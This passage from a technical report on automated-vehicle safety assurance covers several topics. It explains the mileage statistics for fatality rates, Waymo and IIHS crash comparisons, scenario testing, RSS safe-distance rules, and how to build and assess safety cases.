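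This would link single decisions to general safety, but it depends on knowing that nothing else affects the vehicle's behaviour. The diagrams in the pilot by Priyadershi and colleagues omitted rain, motion blur and blocked sensors, all of which changed the planned path. A tester who trusted the diagrams would have cancelled tests of these conditions, even though they were needed. The developer would first have to use the causal model to predict the delay in new scenes, including some chosen by someone else, and then check the predictions against what the vehicle does.

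Some faults lie outside the network. John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York argued in 2021 that developers should link explanations of an AI system to explanations of the human decisions made while building it. Even a perfectly faithful account of the vehicle's braking on the street at dusk would not explain why nobody had required it to slow down for the van.

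## Estimating risk when behaviour cannot be predicted case by case

An assessor who has audited a developer's work and tested its explanations still does not know how often the vehicle will hurt someone. Estimating that rate requires counting injuries over the miles driven. An insurer can predict fairly well how many of its customers will crash next year, even though it cannot predict which ones. The same reasoning works for an ADS if it has driven enough miles and those miles resemble the ones it will drive next.

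### How many miles without a fatal crash

Let r be the number of fatal crashes per mile. If crashes happen independently, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). A developer wants to claim, with confidence C, that the true rate is below r. The claim is justified once a vehicle with rate r would have had a probability of only 1 − C of such a clean record:

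e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

The American rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death. This is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by 0.0000000102. With the rate for the whole of 2025, which NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts at 1.10, the distance is about 272 million miles.

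The formula is standard in reliability engineering. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied it to driverless vehicles and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, so the report concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release.

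If the fleet has one fatal crash, the developer has to calculate the probability that a vehicle with rate r would have had at most one. The condition becomes e^(−rn) × (1 + rn) = 1 − C, and its numerical solution for C = 0.95 is rn = 4.74.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to claim a rate below 1.02 per 100 million, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |

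A vehicle that is safer than human drivers can also fail the test. A vehicle with half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers has only a 22% chance of completing 294 million miles without one, and a vehicle with a tenth as many has a 74% chance. A fatal crash during the test therefore does not show that a vehicle is less safe than human drivers.

Measuring the rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 fatal failures per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which the fleet would have 96 fatal failures. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles,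 which Kalra and Paddock calculated with an exact formula.

The blog Driverless Future made a smaller correction. The American rate counts deaths, but the formula counts events, and one crash can kill several people. Using fatal crashes per mile, the blog calculated 291 million miles instead of 275 million.

### Waymo's crash record

Fleets now drive such distances, but with passengers on board. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million to the end of March, so the company was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace it would cover 294 million miles in about 18 months. Because these miles are driven after deployment, the results come too late to inform the decision to deploy.

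Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It shows its 95% confidence intervals only as bars on charts, so the intervals below are approximate, recalculated from the crash counts.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
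| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The expected figures come from police records and official estimates of traffic on ordinary streets, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the neighbourhoods where its vehicles drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

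Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can easily distort a comparison like this. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo records one crashed vehicle whenever one of its own is in a collision, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make it look almost twice as bad as it is.

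Waymo counts every collision its vehicles are in, whoever caused it. The reduction is smallest, at 48%, for rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has checked the comparison by a different method. Companies have to report even trivial contacts, such as a scraped undercarriage, to NHTSA, whereas people report only some of their crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

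Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes that hurt someone was 81% lower. Waymo vehicles hit another vehicle from behind twice. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human drivers, though this difference could be due to chance.

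Some results are weaker than the average. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on only two crashes. Its rate of collisions with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but with only three collisions the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are consistent with Waymo being either much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. Waymo's later figures are more informative. Its vehicles had nine injury crashes involving cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

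The IIHS study uses an independent method but relies on Waymo's mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage and only Waymo publishes enough data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Disputes over the benchmark

Many critics accept the arithmetic but object to the human benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues point out that it includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It does have one stricter comparison, from a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles led by the insurer Swiss Re. In that study, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims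 than human drivers of recent cars, which tend to have better safety equipment than older ones.

If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as drivers overall, as in the invented city used earlier to compare legal standards, Waymo's vehicles would still have about 64% fewer than careful drivers. But some of the remaining crashes might be ones that a careful driver would easily have avoided.

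Estimates of the human crash rate depend heavily on location. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 1.27. Only part of the difference comes from Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo weights its figure towards the busy districts it serves, while IIHS averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen. For all reportable crashes, IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix.

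The record also covers a narrow range of conditions. According to Quartz, analysts object that the vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall and that it cannot adjust for the time of day with its data. Comparing driving under similar conditions makes the result fair for those streets, but it does not show how safe the vehicles would be in a snowy city.

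Another complication is that nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crashes had nobody on board, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because they are so rare that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. According to IIHS figures, human drivers in the study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of 1.02 mainly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and excludes motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile.

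At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Waymo's vehicles were involved in none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of also having none. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about six, and Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95% confidence only if its vehicles had been involved in no more than one. Waymo (2026) calculated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, so the absence of such crashes there would be weak evidence that its vehicles were safer.

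Results for rare outcomes also depend heavily on definitions. Miller (2026) quotes an Impact NYC analysis that found Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller rejects that finding, and it is hard to reconcile with Waymo's count of three such crashes in 271.3 million miles. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Teoh and colleagues used the severity that companies report to NHTSA and counted two serious crashes in 50 million miles. That is more than three times Waymo's later rate, although the difference could be due to chance with so few crashes.

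### What an update does to past mileage

All these totals combine many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal practice in road safety research, where studies of automatic braking often pool several manufacturers' systems. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting them by version would weaken the statistics.

Suppose that Waymo replaced its software every six weeks. At its 2026 pace, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about five crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, so if a version had none, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its rate was at least 40% lower than theirs. Human drivers would have only about half a fatal crash on average over the same distance, so a version with no fatal crashes would provide almost no evidence that it was safer in this respect. Waymo would replace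 each version long before it had driven far enough to provide that evidence.

Miles driven with an earlier version of the software still count as evidence of safety if the developer can show that the new version behaves like the old one. This is easier when engineers have changed one program in a modular system than when they have retrained an end-to-end network, since retraining can alter the response to any scene. Rerunning the new version on recorded drives will reveal many differences, but only in situations the fleet has already encountered.

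Waymo's justification is instead that it approves each release through its safety case and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works. The long record then supports a claim about how Waymo approves software, so the relevant count is releases rather than miles. If 20 releases in a row had contained no serious defect, the same statistics would let Waymo claim with 95% confidence that the chance of one in the next release is below 14%, but a regulator would probably want stronger assurance.

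### How a good average can hide a rare failure

Suppose that an ADS fails to see, and so hits, every pedestrian who steps out from behind a van with a mirrored side panel, and that a pedestrian does this once in 50 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, the defect would cause about five crashes. These would hardly stand out among 183 injury crashes, and the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would still be about 82%.

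The defect also makes future crashes harder to predict from the past average. If a delivery company put mirrored panels on all its vans, the situation might arise once every million miles. The defect alone would then cause one crash per million miles, which is higher than Waymo's rate of injury crashes from all causes. Human drivers make different mistakes, so their errors tend to average out, but every vehicle in a driverless fleet may run the same software and make the same mistake on the same day. The mileage formula assumes that crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate, and a shared defect breaks both assumptions.

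Two journalists disagree about what the same record shows. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that driverless cars make mistakes people would not, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often this happens compared with the human mistakes the cars avoid, and puts the overall reduction in harm at 80% to 90%. The reply is right about total harm so far. But a developer that knows about a strange mistake can usually correct it for the whole fleet, so a good average does little to justify leaving it uncorrected.

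### Scenario tests and coverage of the ODD

Developers look for such failures by testing scenarios deliberately instead of waiting for them. Krook and colleagues explain that the tests have to run in a closed loop, in which the vehicle's actions change what happens next, and that they must represent every environment in the ODD. The developer then combines the results with estimates of how often each scenario occurs:

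risk per mile = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per mile × probability of a crash in each encounter)

For crashes with pedestrians, an invented estimate might look like this:

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Probability of a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | 5,000 | 1 in 5 million | 0.001 |
| Pedestrian behind a van, daylight | 40 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.002 |
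| Pedestrian behind a van, dusk | 5 | 1 in 500 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | 0.013 |

The rarest scenario accounts for more than three-quarters of the risk. On the road, the fleet would have one such crash every 100 million miles. In simulation, the developer can run 50,000 encounters at dusk, see about 100 crashes and estimate the probability of a crash to within about 20%.

The total leaves out any scenario missing from the list, so developers also measure coverage, the share of the ODD's conditions that they have tested. Suppose they describe each scene by six features, such as lighting and the pedestrian's clothing, and allow five values for each, which gives 15,625 combinations. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, which takes only 25 well-chosen scenes. Those scenes include at most one in five of the possible combinations of any three features, so a test set with 100% pairwise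 coverage can still miss a failure that occurs only when three values coincide, such as dim light, a dark coat and a van.

Coverage also depends on someone listing the right features. If nobody listed mirrored panels, no amount of testing over the six features will reveal the defect. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers can reduce but never eliminate the uncertainty of an open world. They conclude that developers must keep monitoring their vehicles on the road and, in severe cases, ground the fleet until they have corrected the problem.

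### What makes a simulator credible

If the real probability of a crash at dusk were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 500, the total risk in the table would be about four times as high. The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on how accurately the simulator models driving at dusk.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to show five things about its simulation tools: what they can represent, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, whether the people using them are competent, and whether they suit the ODD in question. The strongest evidence is a correct prediction made before the real test. For example, the developer simulates a dummy stepping out from behind a van on a test track, records the predicted stopping point, and then runs the test with a real vehicle. If the predictions are off by up to a metre, a simulated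 stop 60 centimetres short of a pedestrian does not count as a pass.

Braking is easier to simulate than what a camera sees in poor light, because the physics of braking is well understood. A network may recognise a computer-generated pedestrian more easily than a real one, or it may make errors on simulated images unlike any it was trained on. Developers can replay real recordings instead, but the recorded images don't change in response to the software's actions. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recording still shows the view from a vehicle that braked later.

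Simulated people also have to behave plausibly. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second figure depends on how Waymo reconstructed the other driver's movements. The study is useful evidence about deaths, for which there is too little road data, but it relies on the company's own simulator and cannot include crashes that only an ADS would have.

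### Keeping a safe distance without predicting behaviour

A developer can also limit what the vehicle may do, whatever its planner decides. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, proposed a set of such limits called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

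d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. While it responds, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and then it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared:

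- While responding, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres, and reaches 21.5 metres per second.
- It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
- The minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

A monitor compares the actual gap with this figure many times a second and makes the car brake if the gap is too small. It does not have to predict whether the front car will brake, because the formula already assumes the worst within the stated limits. It also works without an explanation of why a neural network made the car accelerate. As long as the assumptions hold, the rear car cannot hit the front one.

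The guarantee holds only if those assumptions are true. If the developer assumes that its car will always brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the minimum distance falls to about 24 metres, which allows smoother driving in traffic. But if a wet road limits the braking to 4, and the front car brakes at 8, the rear car hits it at about 28 mph.

No rule can guard against everything, including every pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. A vehicle that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop within 15 metres from about 25 mph. To stop for someone who steps out 2 metres ahead, it would have to pass every parked van at no more than about 6 mph. RSS therefore requires the vehicle to allow only for reasonable behaviour by people it cannot see, so it may still hit someone who behaves unreasonably. Since a vehicle can obey every rule and still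 be in a fatal crash, its crash rate cannot be worked out from the rules alone.

### IEEE 2846 and errors of perception

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers models of this kind without requiring RSS or any other particular one. For a set of common scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that a developer must consider about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard a car in front might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. It leaves developers to decide which values are reasonable. Two developers can both follow the standard while one keeps a gap of 43 metres and the other 24, so an assessor has to ask each for evidence that its figures suit the roads in its ODD.

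Even with sound values, the monitor relies on what the sensors report. Suppose that the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second but the ADS measures 20. The safe distance is about 54 metres, but the monitor accepts 43. If the ADS misses a pedestrian in the road, the monitor will approve driving towards them at 30 mph. A monitor that shares its perception software with the planner fails at the same time as the planner. Giving the monitor its own radar or lidar helps, provided that the same darkness or rain does not prevent both sets of sensors from working properly.

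Krook and colleagues account for such errors in the argument by setting how often each assumption may fail. On their urban road, a collision above 40 km/h is allowed in at most one in a million encounters with a pedestrian. The developer might allow the assumptions about perception to fail in 8 of every 10 million encounters and those about the brakes in 2, and prove mathematically that no such collision occurs when the assumptions hold.

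The developer must then demonstrate those rates. By the mileage formula, supporting the first rate at 95% confidence would take about 3.7 million encounters without a perception failure. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, that would be 3.7 billion hours of driving. But Krook and colleagues point out that developers can sometimes check such assumptions without driving the whole vehicle in a closed loop, for example by running the perception software on recorded scenes. A large fleet could realistically record millions of encounters, although successive images of the same pedestrian count as only one because their errors tend to share a cause.

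## Combining the kinds of evidence in one safety case

Conformity with standards, explanations of behaviour and measured performance support different claims. Whoever writes a safety case has to decide which evidence supports which claim, and show that the claims together support the conclusion. An assessor then checks both.

### One branch for the pedestrian at dusk

In the earlier risk estimate, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van at dusk five times in every million miles, and one such encounter in 500 ended in a collision. That makes one collision in 100 million miles. Suppose the developer has argued elsewhere in the safety case that this rate is acceptable. The top claim of the branch is then:

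*At dusk, on streets within the ODD, the ADS hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at most once in 100 million miles.*

One in 500 is the same as 20 in 10,000. The developer divides these 20 collisions among four possible causes and adds a fifth subclaim about software updates. All the figures are invented.

| Subclaim | Collisions allowed per 10,000 encounters | Main evidence | Defeater |
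|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A vehicle that passes at 20 mph and brakes promptly can stop for almost everyone who steps out | 12 | Braking tests, and fleet recordings of how far ahead people appear | The recordings omit people whom the ADS never detected |
| 2. The ADS passes parked vans at 20 mph or less | 1 | Fleet logs of speeds past vans | The ADS slows only where a van narrows its lane |
| 3. Full braking begins within half a second of the pedestrian's appearance | 6 | Tests on unseen images, in simulation and with dummies on a track | The tests include nobody in a dark coat |
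| 4. The brakes and computers carry out the braking command | 1 | ISO 26262 records and an audit of them | The carmaker assumed that a driver would press harder if power assistance failed |
| 5. Subclaims 1 to 4 stay true after every software update | – | Release procedure, repeated tests and safety performance indicators (SPIs) | The fleet logs date from before the developer retrained the network |

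The developer can add the four shares without assuming that the failures are independent, because the chance that at least one of them occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

### Which evidence supports which subclaim

Conformity with standards can provide most of the evidence for subclaim 4. Showing through road testing that the hardware meets the ASIL D limit on failures would take about 300 million hours without a failure, so the developer relies on design analysis, component data and an audit of the work. The defeater remains until the carmaker shares its analysis.

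Conformity supports subclaims 1 and 5 but is not enough to establish them. The developer has a rule about vans because of the ISO 21448 analysis, and an auditor can confirm that every release went through the same tests. Neither fact shows how far ahead people step out, or whether the tests would catch a change in behaviour.

Subclaim 2 needs road data, which are easy to collect because vehicles often pass parked vans. About 30,000 logged passes with none above 20 mph would support the limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Subclaim 3 would need about 5,000 encounters without late braking. At five encounters per million miles, the fleet would have to drive a billion miles. The developer therefore has to stage the encounters in simulation and on a track, and then justify relying on the simulator.

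For subclaim 2, a decision explanation shows why the ADS slowed, which neither the audit nor the logs reveal. Suppose nearly all the logged passes took place on narrow streets. A planner trace shows that the ADS slowed because the van left too little room in the lane, and that the planner gave no weight to people who might be hidden. On a wider street, the same ADS would pass at 30 mph. Because the documents included the requirement and the logged speeds were correct, only the trace gave engineers a reason to test wide streets.

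The result of that test goes into the case as counter-evidence. Once the developer has corrected the planner, new traces could help support the broader claim that the ADS slows for anything large enough to hide a person. Engineers would first have to show that the traces are faithful.

### Two published templates

A safety case can start from a published template. In the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, Wagner and Carlan divide the claim that the vehicle is "safe enough" for its ODD into three pillars. "Live It Right" concerns the organisation, "Engineer It Right" the design and testing, and "Operate It Right" what happens on the road. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) derive their structure from ten requirements, based on the literature and their own experience of writing and assessing such arguments. They applied this structure to Level 4 lorries that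 drive between logistics centres.

Wagner and Carlan put most of the standards under "Engineer It Right". The developer supplies the documents that the standards require, along with independent assessments of conformity. Wagner and Carlan accept audits as evidence that operational controls are in place, but point out that audits measure an operation's inputs rather than its outcomes. They therefore attach SPIs to the claims. Collisions and near misses test claims near the top of the argument, while missed detections test claims lower down and can give earlier warning.

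Loba and colleagues separate a product argument, about the vehicle, from a process argument, about the organisation. They put conformity with voluntary standards and compliance with the law under the process argument, which departs from the literature they build on. A certificate therefore supports the claim that the organisation works properly, and the developer needs other evidence that the vehicle drives safely. They also expect the developer to justify its choice of standards, because the industry has not agreed on a list.

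Neither template has a separate branch for learned components. Wagner and Carlan treat machine learning as one reason for restricting operation, for example to routes that avoid school zones and cycle lanes. They suggest using the argument patterns from AMLAS to fill in the lower claims. In the structure by Loba and colleagues, the product argument would cover a detector's errors scenario by scenario, as hazards that the developer has to reduce.

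*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for a learned sensor. The template combines confidence from real and simulated trials with confidence from the development process, and includes a list of defeaters.

The process argument of Loba and colleagues makes it harder to mistake conformity for safety, while Wagner and Carlan give more guidance on what to measure after launch. Neither template has a specific place for explanations of the vehicle's decisions. The closest is the "soundness argument" that Loba and colleagues require, in which the developer records how it looked for weaknesses in its own safety case.

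### Arguing by eliminating doubts

An author can also build the whole case by listing reasons to doubt each claim. Confidence rises as evidence removes these doubts. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recount in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied this idea to safety cases in *Eliminative Induction*, and it later became known as eliminative argumentation.

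*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sets out three types of defeater. In the branch about the pedestrian, they might be:

- Rebutting, a reason why a claim might be false: the ADS slows only where a van narrows its lane.
- Undermining, a reason to distrust the evidence: simulated pedestrians are easier to see than real ones.
- Undercutting, a gap in the reasoning: collisions might have a cause other than the four in the table.

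The software company BlackBerry QNX adopted the method for its own safety cases. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer to argue that the system is unsafe, which puts confirmation bias to good use.

Goodenough and his colleagues proposed scoring a case by how many of its defeaters have been resolved, such as 4 out of 5. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method leaves undefined how much each resolved defeater adds to confidence. If the unresolved defeater in the branch is the missing dark coats, 4 out of 5 is alarming. Adding and resolving 15 trivial defeaters would raise the score to 19 out of 20 without changing the vehicle. The method also addresses only the doubts that somebody thought of.

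### How Assurance 2.0 tests the reasoning

Assurance 2.0 keeps the search for defeaters but starts with a positive argument. Bloomfield and Rushby require every step to be deductive, so the claim above must be true if its subclaims are. If the subclaims only suggest that the claim is true, Bloomfield and Rushby assume that something is missing, and the gap could hide a danger.

The missing condition goes into the safety case as a "side-claim". The branch needs a side-claim that the four causes are the only ones and that encounters occur at most five times per million miles. Anyone can then challenge it, for instance by pointing out that the ADS might stop correctly and then move off while the pedestrian is still in front of it. The developer would have to add a subclaim about moving off and fit any collisions from that cause within the 20.

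Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what somebody measured from what the author wants to conclude. They illustrate this with American bombers in the Second World War. The engines needed armour, even though returning aircraft had fewer bullet holes around the engines (1.11 per square foot) than in the fuselage (1.73). The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the count covered only aircraft that had survived, and that those with heavy damage to the engines had not come back.

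The fleet recordings behind subclaim 1 may have the same flaw. If the vehicle records a pedestrian only when the ADS detects one, the data omit people who appeared very close and went undetected, so the developer has measured only how far ahead detected pedestrians appear. Cameras fixed to lamp posts could record the pedestrians the ADS missed.

To judge how much a piece of evidence E supports a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One of their measures comes from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good:

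weight of evidence = log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ]

Suppose claim C is that the ADS slows for any van that could hide a person, and the only alternative is that it slows for narrow lanes. Logs from narrow streets would look the same either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weight of evidence, its base-10 logarithm, is zero, however many times the fleet passes a van there. If the ADS also slows for vans on wide streets, and had a 1% chance of doing so under the alternative, the ratio is about 100 and the weight is about 2.

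A claim with a defeater attached, and everything that depends on that claim, counts as unsupported until the developer has dealt with the defeater. Small doubts that the developer accepts can still add up, and Bloomfield and Rushby remark that 10 minor doubts might be acceptable but not 100. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI misuse, notes that practitioners have to set such thresholds themselves.

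The method is hardest to apply to learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about conventional systems, such as flight controls, and expect a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a pedestrian detector. The branch only partly avoids this problem. Its subclaim 3 is about how often braking is late, which tests can support without showing how the network recognises people.

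### What doubt about the argument does to the risk

Even a careful argument may be wrong, and the top claim gives the collision rate only if it is right. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on unlikely catastrophes, gives a formula that includes both possibilities:

expected rate = P(argument sound) × rate if sound + P(argument flawed) × rate if flawed

Suppose that the assessor is 99% confident in the argument, and that the rate would be 100 times worse if it were wrong. Per 100 million miles:

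0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

The expected rate is about two collisions in 100 million miles, twice the claimed rate, and half of it comes from the 1% chance of a flaw. With 95% confidence, the expected rate is 5.95. A developer who then cut the claimed rate tenfold, to 0.1, would reduce the expected rate only to about 5.1. Raising confidence in the original argument to 99% would reduce it to 1.99.

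The factor of 100 is a judgement, but the assessor can check whether it is reasonable. It means a collision in one out of five encounters, which is possible if the ADS does not slow for vans and often misses dark coats. The rate could not be more than 500 times the claimed one, because at 500 times the vehicle would hit every pedestrian who stepped out.

The 99% is harder to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby once calculated confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in its subclaims. Five subclaims at 95% each give 77%, and each would need about 99.8% for the overall figure to reach 99%. But deleting one of the five raises the result to 81%, so an author could increase the calculated confidence by removing part of the argument.

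Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend this calculation for general use. Their new method considers why each subclaim is there, so two different kinds of evidence for the same claim can increase confidence. The method still uses expert judgements as inputs, and Bloomfield and Rushby apply it only after checking the logic and the defeaters.

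A fleet needs about 300 million miles without a collision to support the claimed rate by mileage alone, but far fewer miles can reduce the doubt. If the true rate were 100 times worse, or one collision per million miles, the fleet would have only a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without one. After 3 million collision-free miles, the probability of a flaw this serious therefore falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the expected rate falls from 1.99 to about 1.05 collisions per 100 million miles.

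This works only if the miles driven cover the conditions in the claim, and the driving would hardly change the probability of a milder flaw that made the rate five times worse. Still, the kinds of evidence reinforce one another, because the argument makes a low rate credible and a modest amount of driving can expose a large mistake in that argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar combination for aircraft. Without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours in testing without a failure has only about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without one. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, the same test makes it likely to run another 10*n* hours without a critical failure. A company can therefore begin with a few vehicles and expand as the record grows, but it needs good grounds for the initial 95% confidence.

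### The assessor's procedure

Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to review the developer's argument, not to rebuild it, though assessors may commission analyses of their own. For the branch about the pedestrian, an assessor could work in this order:

1. Pin down the top claim. It should specify the ODD, the software version and the acceptable rate. The claim above omits the version, so the assessor sends it back.
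2. Follow every subclaim down to evidence, a stated assumption or a recorded doubt. Anything that ends nowhere is unsupported.
3. Suppose that all the subclaims are true and look for a way in which the vehicle could still hit the pedestrian. This is how an assessor might discover that nobody had considered the vehicle moving off again.
4. Compare what each piece of evidence measures with what the claim needs. Check the scope of each standard, the faithfulness of each explanation and a sample of raw logs taken directly from the vehicles.
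5. Read the defeaters, including those the developer has refuted, and add new ones. Run some tests on scenes that the developer has not seen, such as dark coats on wide streets.
6. Add up the remaining doubts and calculate how the expected rate changes if the argument is wrong.
7. Accept the claim, reject it or accept a narrower one, such as driving in daylight only. Record the reasons and what would reopen the decision.

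The calculation comes late because an assessor who began with it could produce a precise figure for an argument that omits a whole cause of collisions.

### Signs of a weak case

Some evidence only repeats the claim it is meant to support. To show that the ADS detects pedestrians reliably, a developer might cite a design review that concluded it does. If the review cites no measurements, the assessor learns only that some engineers agree with the claim. An assessor can identify such evidence by asking what result would have counted against the claim. In a track test, one such result would be the vehicle hitting the dummy.

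A developer who picks explanations after seeing them can illustrate almost any account of the vehicle's behaviour. An assessor shown 50 heat maps, each brightest on the pedestrian, should therefore ask how many the developer made and who chose these 50. The evidence is more convincing if the developer fixes a rule in advance, such as explaining every tenth hard stop in a given month, and submits all the results.

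Conformity with a standard is weak evidence for a claim outside the standard's scope. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) sorts standards by whether they supply definitions, processes or checklists. It lists the taxonomy behind the Level 4 label as supplying only definitions, so the taxonomy cannot support any of the subclaims in the branch. The ISO 26262 records support the claim about brakes, but they are not evidence against the defeater about dark coats.

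The assessor should also be suspicious of a case with no recorded counter-evidence. Tests of complicated systems often fail, so a file with no failures suggests that the tests were easy or that somebody removed the bad results. For this branch, the file should record that the ADS once slowed only in narrow lanes, and include the test that exposed the problem and the results after the correction.

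## Investigating failures and revising the safety case

The safety case for the pedestrian at dusk allows one collision in 100 million miles, so a single collision does not prove it wrong. A fleet that exactly met this limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one collision in its first 10 million miles, and about a 0.5% chance of two or more. Investigators usually learn more by checking the subclaims, because the details of one event can refute them.

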